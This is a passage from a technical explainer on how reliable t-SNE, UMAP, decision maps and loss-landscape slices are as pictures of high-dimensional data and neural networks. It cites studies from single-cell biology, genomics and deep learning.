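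We can build data with this property by giving each point an extra axis of its own, on which that point has the value √(C/2) and every other point has 0. Any two points then differ by √(C/2) on each of their two extra axes, which adds C/2 + C/2 = C to their squared distance. With C = 96, each point moves about 6.9 units along its own axis.

The general theorem is that for any dataset divided into clusters, and any fraction between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with that fraction of the original silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE maps, whatever the perplexity. In one case, the map has a perfect score of 1 while the data's score is arbitrarily close to 0.

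Bergam and colleagues also built such an impostor from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, each described by 50 numbers. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each, and computed coordinates that match the new distances. The t-SNE maps of the real cells and the impostor are nearly identical, even though all the cells in the impostor are almost equally far apart. Many people reduce their data with PCA first. The match is then no longer exact, but datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps in their tests.

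UMAP also drew much the same clusters for both datasets, though in different positions, and its formula suggests why. UMAP subtracts the distance to a point's nearest neighbour from that point's other distances, so adding a constant to all the plain distances has no effect. Adding a constant to the squared distances does change the weights of the links between neighbours, but the same points stay linked.

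Whether this is a fault depends on what the private axes contain. If they contain measurement noise, removing their effect is useful, and Bergam and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work values t-SNE's formula for this reason. Independent noise in many dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, much as private axes do, and the recovery theorem relies on this property. The two Gaussian clusters with centres 30 apart have a silhouette score of only about 0.05, but a map that separates them shows real structure. It would still mislead a viewer who took the gap as a measure of how different the clusters are. If the private axes contain real content, such as whatever is unique to each passage a language model reads, the map hides most of what distinguishes one point from another.

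### Nearly equidistant data

Multiplying all distances by a constant doesn't change a t-SNE map either, since the widths grow or shrink to match. Shrinking any dataset until its squared distances are below 0.01, then adding 1 to each of them, therefore puts them all between 1 and 1.01 without changing the map. So every map that t-SNE can produce can also come from points that are almost equidistant.

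Two datasets can therefore agree on every squared distance to within about 1% and still have completely different maps. Bergam and colleagues demonstrated this by making tiny changes to the same arrangement of 200 equidistant points, from which t-SNE produced a variety of unrelated maps. UMAP was similarly unstable on these data.

The theorem shows that differences too small to matter for most purposes can determine the whole map, which is relevant because high-dimensional vectors are often close to equidistant. It doesn't show that equidistant points with a little random noise will form convincing clusters, because each tiny change in these demonstrations is a shrunken copy of a dataset that has the structure in the picture.

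### One added point

An even smaller change can erase clusters. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated them clearly. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA plot barely changed.

In 2,000 dimensions, the squared distance between two of the original points is about 4,000, but the squared distance from each to the average is only about 2,000. The added point, which sits at the average, is therefore every point's nearest neighbour, an extreme case of a hub. At a perplexity of 30, it takes roughly half of each point's probability. To bring the perplexity back up to 30, the software widens the Gaussians, which spreads the other half thinly over a large share of the dataset. The extra probability that each point gave to its own cluster, which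 held the clusters together on the page, is then much smaller.

At a perplexity of 1, the smallest possible, t-SNE assigns all of each point's probability to its nearest neighbour. The paper proves that in this case, after adding one point, a set of equidistant points and a two-cluster set with a silhouette score of 0.42 have the same possible maps.

The effect also appears with text. Bergam and colleagues took 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, each represented by 1,024 numbers from the language model RoBERTa. Adding 220 points made by averaging articles halved the map's silhouette score. They chose these points to disrupt the map, but people also add averages to plots for other reasons, such as marking the centre of each group. It is safer to compute the map without them. UMAP was less affected by a single added point, though several could still change the shape of its clusters.

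### Hidden outliers

In the same test with news articles, adding 1,100 very distant points barely changed the clusters, because t-SNE placed the outliers among the clusters. For each point, t-SNE divides a total probability of 1 among the other points, so even a point a million units from everything else has pᵢⱼ that add up to at least 1/(2n). If its dot were far from all the others on the page, its qᵢⱼ would be close to zero, and the pulls would outweigh the pushes and draw the dot back in.

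Bergam and colleagues proved that, for any data, t-SNE limits how far one dot can stand apart from the rest. They measure this separation as the width of the widest empty strip between that dot and all the others, divided by the largest distance among the others (or by 1, if that distance is less than 1). In a finished t-SNE map of many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27. In practice it was seldom above 0.2, and some outliers landed in the middle of the other dots. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. UMAP also hides outliers, but it tends to put them deep inside clusters, while t-SNE more often leaves them at the edge.

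### The ranking of neighbours

Adding a constant to all squared distances, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, doesn't change their order. The real blood cells and the impostor cells therefore have the same neighbours in the same order, even when the strength of the clusters is lost. This fits the finding by Böhm and colleagues that a list of neighbours alone is enough to produce nearly the same map.

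A cluster in a t-SNE map is therefore some evidence that its members are closer to one another in the original space than to other points, but it doesn't show how much closer. Even the ranking of distances is only partly preserved, because two dimensions cannot reproduce most patterns of neighbours. To find out how distinct the clusters are, one has to measure it on the original vectors, for example with the silhouette score.

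## How far a t-SNE or UMAP map can be trusted in practice

Researchers have tested these maps most thoroughly in single-cell biology, where a typical experiment measures the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. Each cell is therefore a vector with thousands of entries. The usual software reduces these vectors to a few dozen principal components, links each cell to its nearest neighbours and lays out the links with UMAP. *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* still calls this procedure the de facto standard, despite years of dispute about how useful the resulting pictures are.

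### The elephant

Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, compared t-SNE and UMAP maps with the gene measurements behind them. For each cell, they listed the 30 nearest neighbours in the data and the 30 nearest on the map. They computed the Jaccard distance between the two lists, which is the share of all the listed cells that appear on only one list. The average was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, the lists have about 14 cells in common, so a typical cell lost more than half of its nearest neighbours on the map.

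UMAP preserved distances less well. Chari and Pachter selected small groups of cells in which all the cells were about equally far apart. Some groups were tightly packed and others widely spaced, but they looked the same on the UMAP. The ratio of the largest to the smallest distance within a group grew between 4-fold and 200-fold. Some growth is unavoidable in two dimensions, but eight equidistant points can be drawn with a ratio of about 2.2 by placing seven in a ring around one. The limit of two dimensions therefore doesn't explain such large increases in groups this small. The software also has to place thousands of other cells at the same time.

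These distortions can lead to wrong decisions. Chari and Pachter merged two sets of pancreas cells using two methods, which mixed the cells about equally well according to the gene measurements. In the UMAPs, one method appeared to mix them well and the other hardly at all. Chari and Pachter also point out that common software uses the same neighbour graph to find clusters and to draw the map, so a map that matches the clusters does not independently confirm them.

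Picasso, a neural network built to show how little the shape of a map means, can arrange cells into any chosen outline, including an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced this result but objected that both scores measure distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't try to preserve. They added measures based on each cell's ten nearest neighbours:

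| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and two-dimensional PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Map neighbours of the same cell type | over 90% | under 62% |
| True neighbours that remain neighbours on the map | 15% to 40% | under 5% |

The two rows are compatible because, in a cell type with 500 members, a cell can lose eight of its ten nearest neighbours and still have only its own type around it. The type labels came from clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues also simulated cells with known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

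The claim that these maps are as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped plot is therefore wrong. Chari and Pachter's measurements are still valid, and Lause and colleagues agree that the maps distort distances and are unsuitable for quantitative analysis. Lause and colleagues responded only to the elephant argument and did not address the misleading pictures of mixed datasets.

They found that cell types had much higher silhouette scores on the map than in the gene measurements, and take this as a sign that the original distances suffer from the curse of dimensionality and may not be worth preserving. But the scores could also be higher because the map exaggerates the separation between cell types, since t-SNE draws clear clusters even from the nearly equidistant impostor cells of the previous section.

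The remaining disagreement is about whether the maps are useful for exploring data. Chari and Pachter call them counter-productive, while Lause and colleagues recommend them for forming hypotheses that researchers then check in the original data. The second position is more convincing, provided that researchers do check them.

### A map of 245,388 genomes

*Genomic data in the All of Us Research Program* (2024) describes 245,388 genomes from a US research programme, 77% of them from people in communities that biomedical research has historically under-represented. One figure was a UMAP of the genomes coloured by self-reported race, and the colours seemed to form distinct clusters.

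Geneticists objected within days. Ewan Birney of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory warned that many people would see such figures as support for the view that race and genetics closely align (Kozlov, 2024, *‘All of Us’ genetics chart stirs unease over controversial depiction of race*). Alexander Bick, a co-author of the paper, conceded that the figure "fell short of our intended goal". According to Nature's newsletter, he did not plan to submit a correction. The newsletter also quoted the geneticist Roshni Patel, who said that genetic variation is a continuum with no objective division into discrete groups.

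De Bodt and colleagues' maps of a smaller collection, 3,450 genomes from 26 populations, show how UMAP can hide a continuum. UMAP grouped people who share recent ancestry, but it may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one parent's cluster instead of between the two. PCA placed people from Central and South America, who often have European, African and Indigenous ancestry, between other groups. However, its first two components explained only 5.8% of the variance, so the PCA plot leaves out most of the variation. A UMAP map like this shows real ancestry patterns, but the white space between clusters is not evidence of a gap between populations.

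The same fault can affect pictures of neural networks. In *When One Point Is Not Enough*, Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2026) mapped the internal vectors of an image classifier trained on house numbers. One image of a 1, misclassified as a 7, appeared only among the 7s, although its vector was also similar to those of the 1s. To fix this, they draw such a point several times, once in each neighbourhood it belongs to.

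Irizarry (2024) argues in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers* that UMAP is a powerful tool for exploring data but should not be used for published figures. De Bodt and colleagues disagree, because few readers download a dataset and a map at least lets them look at the data critically. The All of Us figure partly supports Irizarry, because a published map reaches people who don't know how the software made it.

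### Repeating the run

UMAP and t-SNE both involve chance, so an obvious check is to run them again. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP repeatedly with its default settings on 31 datasets, making 1,000 maps of most and fewer of the largest. They rotated and scaled the maps to match as closely as possible and measured the remaining differences.

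Stability varied greatly between datasets. For one called circles-3D, the number of apparent clusters and outliers changed from run to run, so two analysts with identical settings could count different numbers of clusters. Maps of a three-dimensional Gaussian cloud, which has no clusters, were almost identical every time, but all showed meaningless dense and sparse patches. Any finite sample has chance clumps, and repeated runs on the same sample can reproduce them.

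Repeated runs therefore expose randomness in the layout but not in the data. Nylund and colleagues also changed the data slightly before each run and took each point's median position across runs. Adding 1% or 5% noise reduced the false patches with little effect on the usual quality scores, while heavier noise damaged local detail. Neural networks allow a stronger check because new inputs are easy to obtain. If the model is run on different text and the map is redrawn, clumps that arose by chance should not reappear with the same kinds of text in them.

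Fixing the starting positions makes a map repeatable but no more accurate. In *LambdaLens*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that layouts from a version of t-SNE for graphs differed by roughly 17% to 27% between random starts. They removed this variation by reusing one start. They also warn that changing a setting such as perplexity changes the neighbour probabilities. A cluster that splits when the perplexity changes may therefore reflect a different set of relationships rather than a better picture of the same ones.

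### Trustworthiness and continuity

Two common scores compare each point's k nearest neighbours on the map with its k nearest in the data. Trustworthiness penalises false neighbours, which are near a point only on the map. The penalty is the number of places by which the false neighbour misses the true list, so with k = 10, a point that ranks 14th in the data costs 4. Continuity penalises lost neighbours in the same way, using their ranks on the map. For n points, with k below n/2, each score is

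1 − 2 × (total penalty) / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))

which is 1 for a perfect map and 0 for the worst possible total.

Suppose five points A, B, C, D and E lie on a line at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12. A map keeps the first four in place but moves E to −0.5. With k = 1, A and E are each other's nearest neighbour on the map, but in the data each is the other's fourth-nearest. Each of these two mismatches adds a penalty of 3, so trustworthiness is 1 − 6/15 = 0.60. A's nearest neighbour in the data, B, is second-nearest on the map, which adds a penalty of 1 to the continuity calculation. E's nearest neighbour in the data, D, is fourth-nearest on the map, which adds 3. Continuity is therefore 1 − 4/15 = 0.73.

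With k = 2, the same map scores 0.47 and 0.53. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, criticise quality scores for depending on such choices and for being hard to interpret when there is only one map. They suggest checking the neighbour graph before the software lays it out. If points with the same label have few links to one another, the layout has little basis for grouping them. If the links exist but the map doesn't show the clusters, the problem is in the layout.

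Even a perfect score doesn't guarantee that the map arranges clusters correctly. If a map has several well-separated clusters of 100 points each and is scored with k = 10, moving whole clusters around the page without letting them touch leaves every point with the same ten neighbours. Both scores therefore stay the same, even if the arrangement of the clusters changes completely.

In *Neural Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization*, Machado dos Reis (2026) tried to produce misleading quality scores by destroying the patterns in a projection and then constructing new ones. He concludes more generally that the scores behave like summary statistics. Very different datasets can have the same average, and a good score likewise cannot fully establish that a map shows true patterns. Low scores are still a useful warning. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*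 describes software that shows where a map is wrong by marking neighbourhoods it has split up and distant points it has placed close together.

### A UMAP of a language model in training

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) uses UMAP to follow a small transformer through training. The model has 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads, which move information between tokens. The paper describes each token in its context by 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one per head. A negative susceptibility suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one that it works against the prediction.

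The map of 260,000 tokens is a long, thin body, called the rainbow serpent, with different types of token in different regions. During training, it thickened as the model developed its induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continues sequences that appeared earlier in the text. The map also has a fin made of spaces that follow other spaces. On average, tokens farther out along the fin have more spaces before them, which suggests that the model distinguishes spaces by how many came before.

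Wang and colleagues chose UMAP for its speed and accuracy in showing local structure, and compared it with PCA on the same data. The first three principal components explained 98.4% of the variance, but a 3D plot of them did not show the fin, because its tokens sat in a dense clump in the middle. The information that separates these tokens apparently lies in the other 13 components, which together explain only 1.6% of the variance.

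The comparison somewhat favours UMAP because UMAP used all 16 dimensions, while the PCA plot showed only three. Plots of the later components might have revealed the fin too. PCA also explains the serpent's shape better than UMAP does. When the researchers drew the principal components onto the map, the first ran along the body and the second ran across it. The body is long because the first component holds 95% of the variance.

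Their checks are more thorough than most. They varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear at every setting. They also trained three more models and found a fin in all of them. In the first model, the fin broke away from the body during training and later rejoined it, but this happened in only one of the other three, so it is not a general stage of development.

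The best evidence for the fin comes from the original 16 numbers rather than from UMAP. Wang and colleagues used the map to decide what to measure, then grouped spacing tokens by how many spaces came before them and averaged the susceptibilities in each group. The averages changed with the number of spaces. They have not worked out how the model counts the spaces, and they note that their tokeniser probably makes the fin more prominent because it produces many separate spaces.

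### The Dagstuhl recommendations

De Bodt and colleagues' review, written after a 2024 seminar at the Dagstuhl computer science centre in Germany, makes 20 recommendations. The first few concern choices made before drawing a map. The method should suit the question, since fine clusters, broad groups and continuous change need different methods. Preprocessing, the distance measure and the number of principal components kept should also be chosen deliberately, because each can change the result.

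During exploration, the review advises people to:

- compare several methods, and vary settings that have a clear meaning, such as the number of neighbours, while leaving technical ones at their defaults
- investigate odd shapes, which may come from errors such as including the sample number as a measurement
- colour the points by the original measurements and by background information
- learn the limitations of each method
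- avoid running clustering, classification or regression on the two map coordinates
- test every hypothesis independently of the map

For a language model, background information could include token position, vector length and source document. If the colours show that a cluster contains only first tokens, the cluster may have little to do with meaning.

Neighbour maps should have no tick marks or axis labels, because these suggest that distances and directions are measurable. Both axes should have the same scale. Colours should suit the data, and points should be drawn in random order so that one group doesn't cover another. If a map is meant to be read like a geographical map, its style can make that clear.

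Authors who publish a map should explain what it cannot show, give the software version and settings, describe what else they tried, and include alternative maps as supplements. If the map is important to the argument, they should also report a measure such as the fraction of neighbours it preserves. According to the review, however, the best achievable score for a dataset is usually unknown, so this measure can't establish that a map is good enough.

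### A distance matrix beside the map

Chari and Pachter recommend calculating the distances between cells or clusters and showing them directly, for instance in a dendrogram (a tree that joins the most similar groups first) or a network diagram. A plain table works too. Suppose a model's vectors for sentences about cats, dogs, cars and trucks form four clusters. A neighbour map might show four islands of similar size with similar gaps between them. A table of average distances in the original space could look like this:

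| | Cats | Dogs | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 4 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Dogs | 5 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Cars | 9 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Trucks | 9 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The diagonal gives the average distance within each group. Cats and dogs barely form separate groups, since a cat sentence is on average 4 from other cat sentences and 5 from dog sentences. Cars and trucks are far more distinct, since a car sentence is on average 1 from other car sentences and 5 from truck sentences. A dendrogram of the averages joins cats with dogs and cars with trucks at a height of 5, then joins animals with vehicles at 9. The map doesn't reliably show any of this, because t-SNE and UMAP adjust to local density and don't preserve distances between clusters.

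In the review by de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP and t-SNE separated mouse brain cells into about a dozen families but did not show how the families group into three classes: inhibitory neurons, excitatory neurons and non-neural cells. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, both showed the classes clearly. A dendrogram of the average distances between families should therefore show the classes too.

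A matrix would also expose the impostor cells, since it shows at once that they are all almost equally far apart.

A full matrix for 10,000 points has 50 million distinct pairs, so in practice people average over groups, which hides any variation within each group. The groups should come from labels or from clustering the original vectors, because groups drawn around islands on the map would repeat the map's errors. A dendrogram imposes a tree even on data with no hierarchy. If the months were arranged in a circle, it would have to cut the circle somewhere and separate two neighbouring months, while a matrix in calendar order would show December and January as close.

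## Slices: plotting a model's behaviour on a line or a plane

Neighbour maps show data as a cloud of dots, whereas a slice shows a function's values on a chosen line or plane. For the plane through a point x with directions u and v, the plot shows

f(x + a·u + b·v)

with a across the page and b up it. With 100 values of each, this takes 10,000 runs of the network, whether x has three coordinates or three million.

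In a slice, unlike a projection, each spot on the page corresponds to exactly one point in the space, and the value plotted there is the network's actual output. If u and v are perpendicular and have length 1, distances on the page are also true distances. But a slice can miss important behaviour outside it. For the two-pixel contrast network from the first section, a slice along the diagonal where the pixels match is a flat line at zero, even though the output rises elsewhere.

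### The plane through three images

For an image classifier, x is an image and f(x) is the predicted class. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues (2022), in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, plotted the predictions on planes through three real images. *Model X-ray* (2024), which uses such plots to detect classifiers with hidden backdoors, sets out the steps for photographs x₁, x₂ and x₃ of a frog, a ship and a dog:

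1. Compute the differences x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₁.
2. Scale the first difference to length 1 to get u. Remove from the second difference whatever part of it lies along u, and scale the rest to length 1 to get v.
3. Run the classifier at each point x₁ + a·u + b·v on a grid, and colour the point by the predicted class.

If the three photographs are all 10 units apart, they appear at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 8.7), the corners of a triangle with the correct side lengths.

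Somepalli and colleagues trained several network designs more than once. The coloured regions looked much the same across runs of one design but differed visibly between designs. However, these planes contain hardly any realistic images. The middle of the triangle, for example, is an equal blend of the frog, ship and dog images. The plots are therefore good evidence of how each design classifies blends of its training images, but they show little about how it classifies ordinary photographs.

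A line between two images is an even simpler slice. According to *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019), most such lines cross the boundary between classes once, with both images far from it. Some lines cross it several times, more often between test images than between training images.

Moving the plane can greatly change what a slice shows. *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) compares two classifiers that identify penguin species from four body measurements. In a slice at high bill depth, the two had very similar boundaries, and one of the three species, the Gentoo, was almost absent. In a slice at low bill depth, one of the classifiers, a random forest, predicted all three species, although the real penguins near that slice were mostly Gentoos. The classifiers made very different predictions in parts of the space with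 no data, but only the second slice showed this.

A slice's directions matter as much as its position. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test photographs and searched for the smallest change to each that alters the predicted class (an adversarial change), then for the smallest such change perpendicular to the first, and so on. The distance to the decision boundary grew slowly as they added directions, and it was usually similar in the directions between them, so each photograph had other classes nearby in a large subspace and not just in a few isolated directions.

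The boundary curved notably more in these subspaces than in random ones. In random subspaces, ordinary networks also looked more like networks trained to resist adversarial changes, which have flatter boundaries. The boundary was flatter between two test photographs than between a photograph and an adversarial image, so a plane through three photographs probably makes the boundary look flatter than it is near each photograph.

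### The loss along a straight line

Researchers also take slices through the space of a network's parameters. The centre is then the full list of parameters, θ, and the function is the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Goodfellow, Vinyals and Saxe (2014), in *Qualitatively characterizing neural network optimization problems*, computed the loss at

(1 − a)θ₀ + aθ₁

where θ₀ is a network's random starting point, θ₁ its trained parameters, and a runs from 0 to 1. Many people had feared that training would get stuck in local minima, hollows in the loss that are not the lowest. In most of the seven models that Goodfellow and colleagues tried, the loss fell in a single smooth slope. A convolutional network, a common design for images, had only a low barrier near the start.

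The plot does not show the path that training took, since the direction from θ₀ to θ₁ is known only after training has found θ₁. In one model, the straight line ran through a second hollow with a high loss, but training went around it.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that even a network with two weights reproduces these plots. Its output is w₁w₂x, and it should output 1 when x = 1, so the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². At the point (a, a) on the line from (0, 0) to a solution at (1, 1), the loss is (1 − a²)², which is nearly flat at first and then falls smoothly to zero.

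The same network shows why a barrier in a slice can mislead. Both (2, ½) and (½, 2) are perfect solutions, but halfway between them, at (1.25, 1.25), the loss is 0.32. The straight line crosses a barrier, although the curve w₁w₂ = 1 joins the two solutions with zero loss all the way. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard (2026), in *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, also found that the straight line between two small networks trained to solve physics equations crossed a high barrier, while a suitably bent path stayed flat.

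Later work weakened the original conclusion. *Revisiting "Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems"* (2020) confirmed the smooth slope on MNIST, but in larger, more modern settings the loss stayed high until close to the trained parameters. Starting the line from a point slightly later in training produced a barrier. Vlaar and Frankle (2021), in *What Can Linear Interpolation of Neural Network Loss Landscapes Tell Us?*, varied the data, starting points and training methods, and found that the shape of the loss along the line did not indicate how test accuracy changed. Whether the plot shows a smooth slope or a barrier is therefore poor evidence of how well a network has trained.

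### Random planes and the size of the weights

In *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2017) plotted the loss on planes through the trained parameters, with two random directions as axes. They wanted to compare how sharply the loss rises around different solutions, because many researchers believe that networks in wide, flat valleys do better on new data.

Such comparisons go wrong if the networks have weights of different sizes. Suppose a network has one hidden neuron and outputs w₂·max(0, w₁x). The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give the same output for every input. If the correct output at x = 1 is 1, both networks have zero loss. Adding 0.1 to w₂ changes the first network's output to 1.1 and its loss to 0.01, but changes the second's output to 2 and its loss to 1. The second network's valley looks a hundred times steeper only because its w₂ is small.

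Li and colleagues saw this effect in a nine-layer image classifier. They trained it with small batches (128 images per step) and with large ones (8,192), and plotted the loss on the line between the two solutions. The small-batch solution lay in a wide valley and the large-batch solution in a narrow one. When they added weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, the large-batch solution had the wider valley. Yet the small-batch network made fewer errors on new images both with and without weight decay. Training with small batches takes more steps in each pass through the data, so weight decay shrinks the weights more, and smaller weights make a valley look narrower.

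Their remedy, filter normalisation, scales the random directions to match the weights. A filter here is the group of weights that produces one neuron's value (in a convolutional network, the small grid of weights that slides across the image). For each filter, they replace the matching part d of the random direction with

(d / ‖d‖) × ‖θ‖

where ‖θ‖ is the length of the filter's own weights. In the one-neuron example, this makes the direction (1, 1) for the first network and (10, 0.1) for the second, apart from signs. A step of 0.1 then increases every weight by 10%, so both networks output 1.21 and have a loss of 0.044. With this correction, the differences between small-batch and large-batch solutions became subtle, and the flatter solutions had lower test error.

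The best-known plots in the paper compare networks with and without skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The surface was chaotic for networks with 56 or 110 layers and no skip connections, but adding the connections made it a smooth bowl that changed little between 20 and 110 layers. Li and colleagues also could not train a 156-layer network without skip connections, which supports what the plots show.

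Filter normalisation does not solve every problem of scale. *Roughness Index for Loss Landscapes of Neural Network Models* (2021) notes that the plot still depends on the random directions chosen. *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks by means of loss landscapes* (2024) finds that in some networks the layers' outputs still explode as the weights move along a normalised direction, and concludes that nobody has yet found an optimal method.

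### Why random slices hide saddles

Random directions are risky mainly because they average the loss's curvature. A point where the loss is level is the bottom of a bowl if the curvature is positive in every direction. If the curvature is negative in some directions, the point is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and the loss can still fall.

The curvatures are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which has one row and one column per parameter. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, each with its own curvature. Along any direction of length 1 with components c₁, …, c_N on those eigenvectors, the curvature is

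λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + … + λ_N c_N²

The squares add up to 1, so this is a weighted average of all the curvatures. In a random direction, each square is about 1/N on average, so no eigenvector gets much weight and the result is close to the plain mean.

Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters, and the loss has a curvature of −10 in 100 of the directions and +1 in the other 9,900. The mean is

(9,900 × 1 − 100 × 10) / 10,000 = 0.89

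and the curvature along a random direction is 0.89 plus or minus 0.015. Every random slice that anyone is likely to draw therefore shows a bowl. A step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.45 in a random direction, but lowers it by 5 along any of the 100 downward ones. For the average to reach zero, about 909 of the directions would have to curve down.

Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, tested how often random planes show a saddle. They used an artificial loss that curves upward in 1,000 directions and downward in 800, equally strongly in each. Only about 0.5% of 10,000 random planes showed the saddle. In another example, with equal numbers of upward and downward directions, about three quarters of the planes showed one.

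Their alternative is to slice along the two Hessian eigenvectors with the most positive and the most negative curvature. Their larger network, DenseNet-121, has about 7 million parameters, so its full Hessian would have some 48 trillion entries, but software can multiply the Hessian by a vector without constructing the whole matrix. Repeating this multiplication finds the eigenvalue with the largest magnitude. Subtracting that value from all the eigenvalues and repeating the search finds the eigenvalue at the opposite extreme.

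| Network | Most negative curvature | Most positive curvature | Random plane | Plane of the two extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | −16.4 | 5,007.9 | minimum | saddle |
| DenseNet-121 | −109.1 | 1,937.5 | minimum | saddle |

For DenseNet-121, a short move along the downward direction cut the loss on the training images to less than a tenth. But the loss on test images was large at that point, so the move did not produce a better classifier.

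Li and colleagues had already warned that a bowl in a random plane shows only that positive curvatures dominate. To check for hidden negative curvature, they computed the ratio of the most negative to the most positive curvature across their plots. The ratio was very small in the smooth-looking regions, below 1% for surfaces like their DenseNet's, and they concluded that the plots had missed no major feature. This check is useful but not decisive, because a single direction with very large positive curvature can make the ratio small. ResNet-56 in the table has a ratio of 0.3% but is still at a saddle.

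Random slices are a good way to measure average curvature. Böttcher and Wheeler fitted parabolas to the loss along random lines, and the mean of the fitted curvatures converged to the correct total about as quickly as a standard method did. A downward bend in a slice also shows that the loss curves downward in that direction, because the slice plots exact loss values. But a bowl in a slice doesn't show that the loss is bowl-shaped in the full space.

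### Flat directions and five-dimensional slices

Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard studied physics-informed networks, which learn to satisfy an equation instead of matching examples. In one test, the network's output was a curve on the interval from 0 to 1. One version of the loss measured how far the curve was from obeying a simple differential equation, and a second used the system's energy. They plotted each loss on nine random planes. Some planes around the random starting parameters contained saddles, but all of the planes around the solution looked smooth, convex and well-conditioned, meaning about equally steep in every direction.

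They also computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian, which support only part of this impression. The most negative curvature shrank to about zero during training, so near the solution the loss curves upwards or stays level. But a few directions were steep and nearly all the others were flat, so the loss was poorly conditioned. The contours look round in a random plane because both axes average over the same mixture of steep and flat directions.

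The flat directions extend a long way. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard started from a solution and took 500 steps, each in the direction of least curvature. They ended up about 20 units away, 2.5 times the length of the parameter vector, but the loss had changed by less than a billionth. Part of the reason is that the network's last layer combines 20 curves, but only 11 to 13 of them were independent, so many changes to the weights cancel out.

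One response to these problems is to slice along more than two directions. *Landscaper* (Chen, Hadler and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package that computes the loss on a grid spanned by the top two to five eigenvectors of the Hessian. Computing time limits the number of directions, because each one added multiplies the number of grid points. On one high-end graphics processor, a two-dimensional grid took 73 seconds and a three-dimensional grid took 927. If the time kept growing by the same factor, a five-dimensional grid would take about 42 hours.

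Nobody can draw a five-dimensional surface, so the software summarises it as a merge tree. If water rose through the landscape, each hollow would start as a separate pool, and the tree would record the level at which two pools join. In a model that predicts the outcomes of chemical reactions, hollows that seemed separate in three dimensions belonged to a single valley in five. The apparent barrier between them came from leaving out directions, as in the two-weight example. In another model, which had one curvature much larger than the rest, extra dimensions barely changed the picture.

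Chen and colleagues conclude that five dimensions capture the connections much better than three. This is reasonable, but hollows that remain separate in five dimensions may join in a sixth, or along a curved path that leaves the subspace. Directions of strong positive curvature can also displace those of negative curvature. In ResNet-56, with curvatures of −16.4 and 5,007.9, the top five directions might well all curve upwards.

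The package also uses the tree to compute a roughness score based on the depth and size of the hollows. For a 20-layer ResNet, Chen and colleagues report that skip connections cut the score about fortyfold. Without them, the score averaged 0.0057 with a standard deviation of 0.0098 across training runs, so a few rough runs may account for most of the difference. Li and colleagues had seen hardly any effect at that depth.

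### Decision maps

Most points on a plane through three images are unrealistic inputs. Decision maps are meant to stay closer to the data. The software first projects the data to two dimensions, for example with UMAP. It then learns an inverse projection, a function that turns any position on the plot back into a full input. Finally, it runs the classifier on the input for every pixel and colours the pixel by the predicted class. The resulting image appears to show how the classifier divides its whole input space.

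Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision Maps*, measured how much of the data space three such methods cover. They converted every pixel of a 500 × 500 map back to a point in the data space, grouped each point with its 120 nearest neighbours, and counted the principal components needed to explain 95% of the group's variance. The count was two almost everywhere for two of the methods. It averaged about 2.2 for the third, DeepView, and the few higher values fell to nearly two when Wang and Telea sampled those areas more densely. For the MNIST images themselves, the count was 53. Each map therefore shows a single curved sheet through the data space, and its boundaries are only the lines where that sheet crosses the classifier's true boundaries.

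A decision map is in effect a slice along a curved surface that the software determines. On a flat slice, the reader knows exactly where each pixel lies and can measure distances, but a decision map may stretch the surface in one place and fold it in another.

The choice of sheet affects what the map shows. Wang and Telea mapped six classifiers for flowers described by only three measurements, so that they could also draw the true boundaries in 3D. A decision tree had assigned one species to two separate regions, but only one of the three methods produced a map showing both. The maps did correctly show which classifiers had smooth boundaries and which had jagged ones. DeepView's sheet stayed close to the training points, so it showed behaviour in and around the data. The other two sheets were smoother and showed more of how the classifier extrapolates. None of the methods is designed to cover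 the area around the true boundary, which is arguably the most interesting part.

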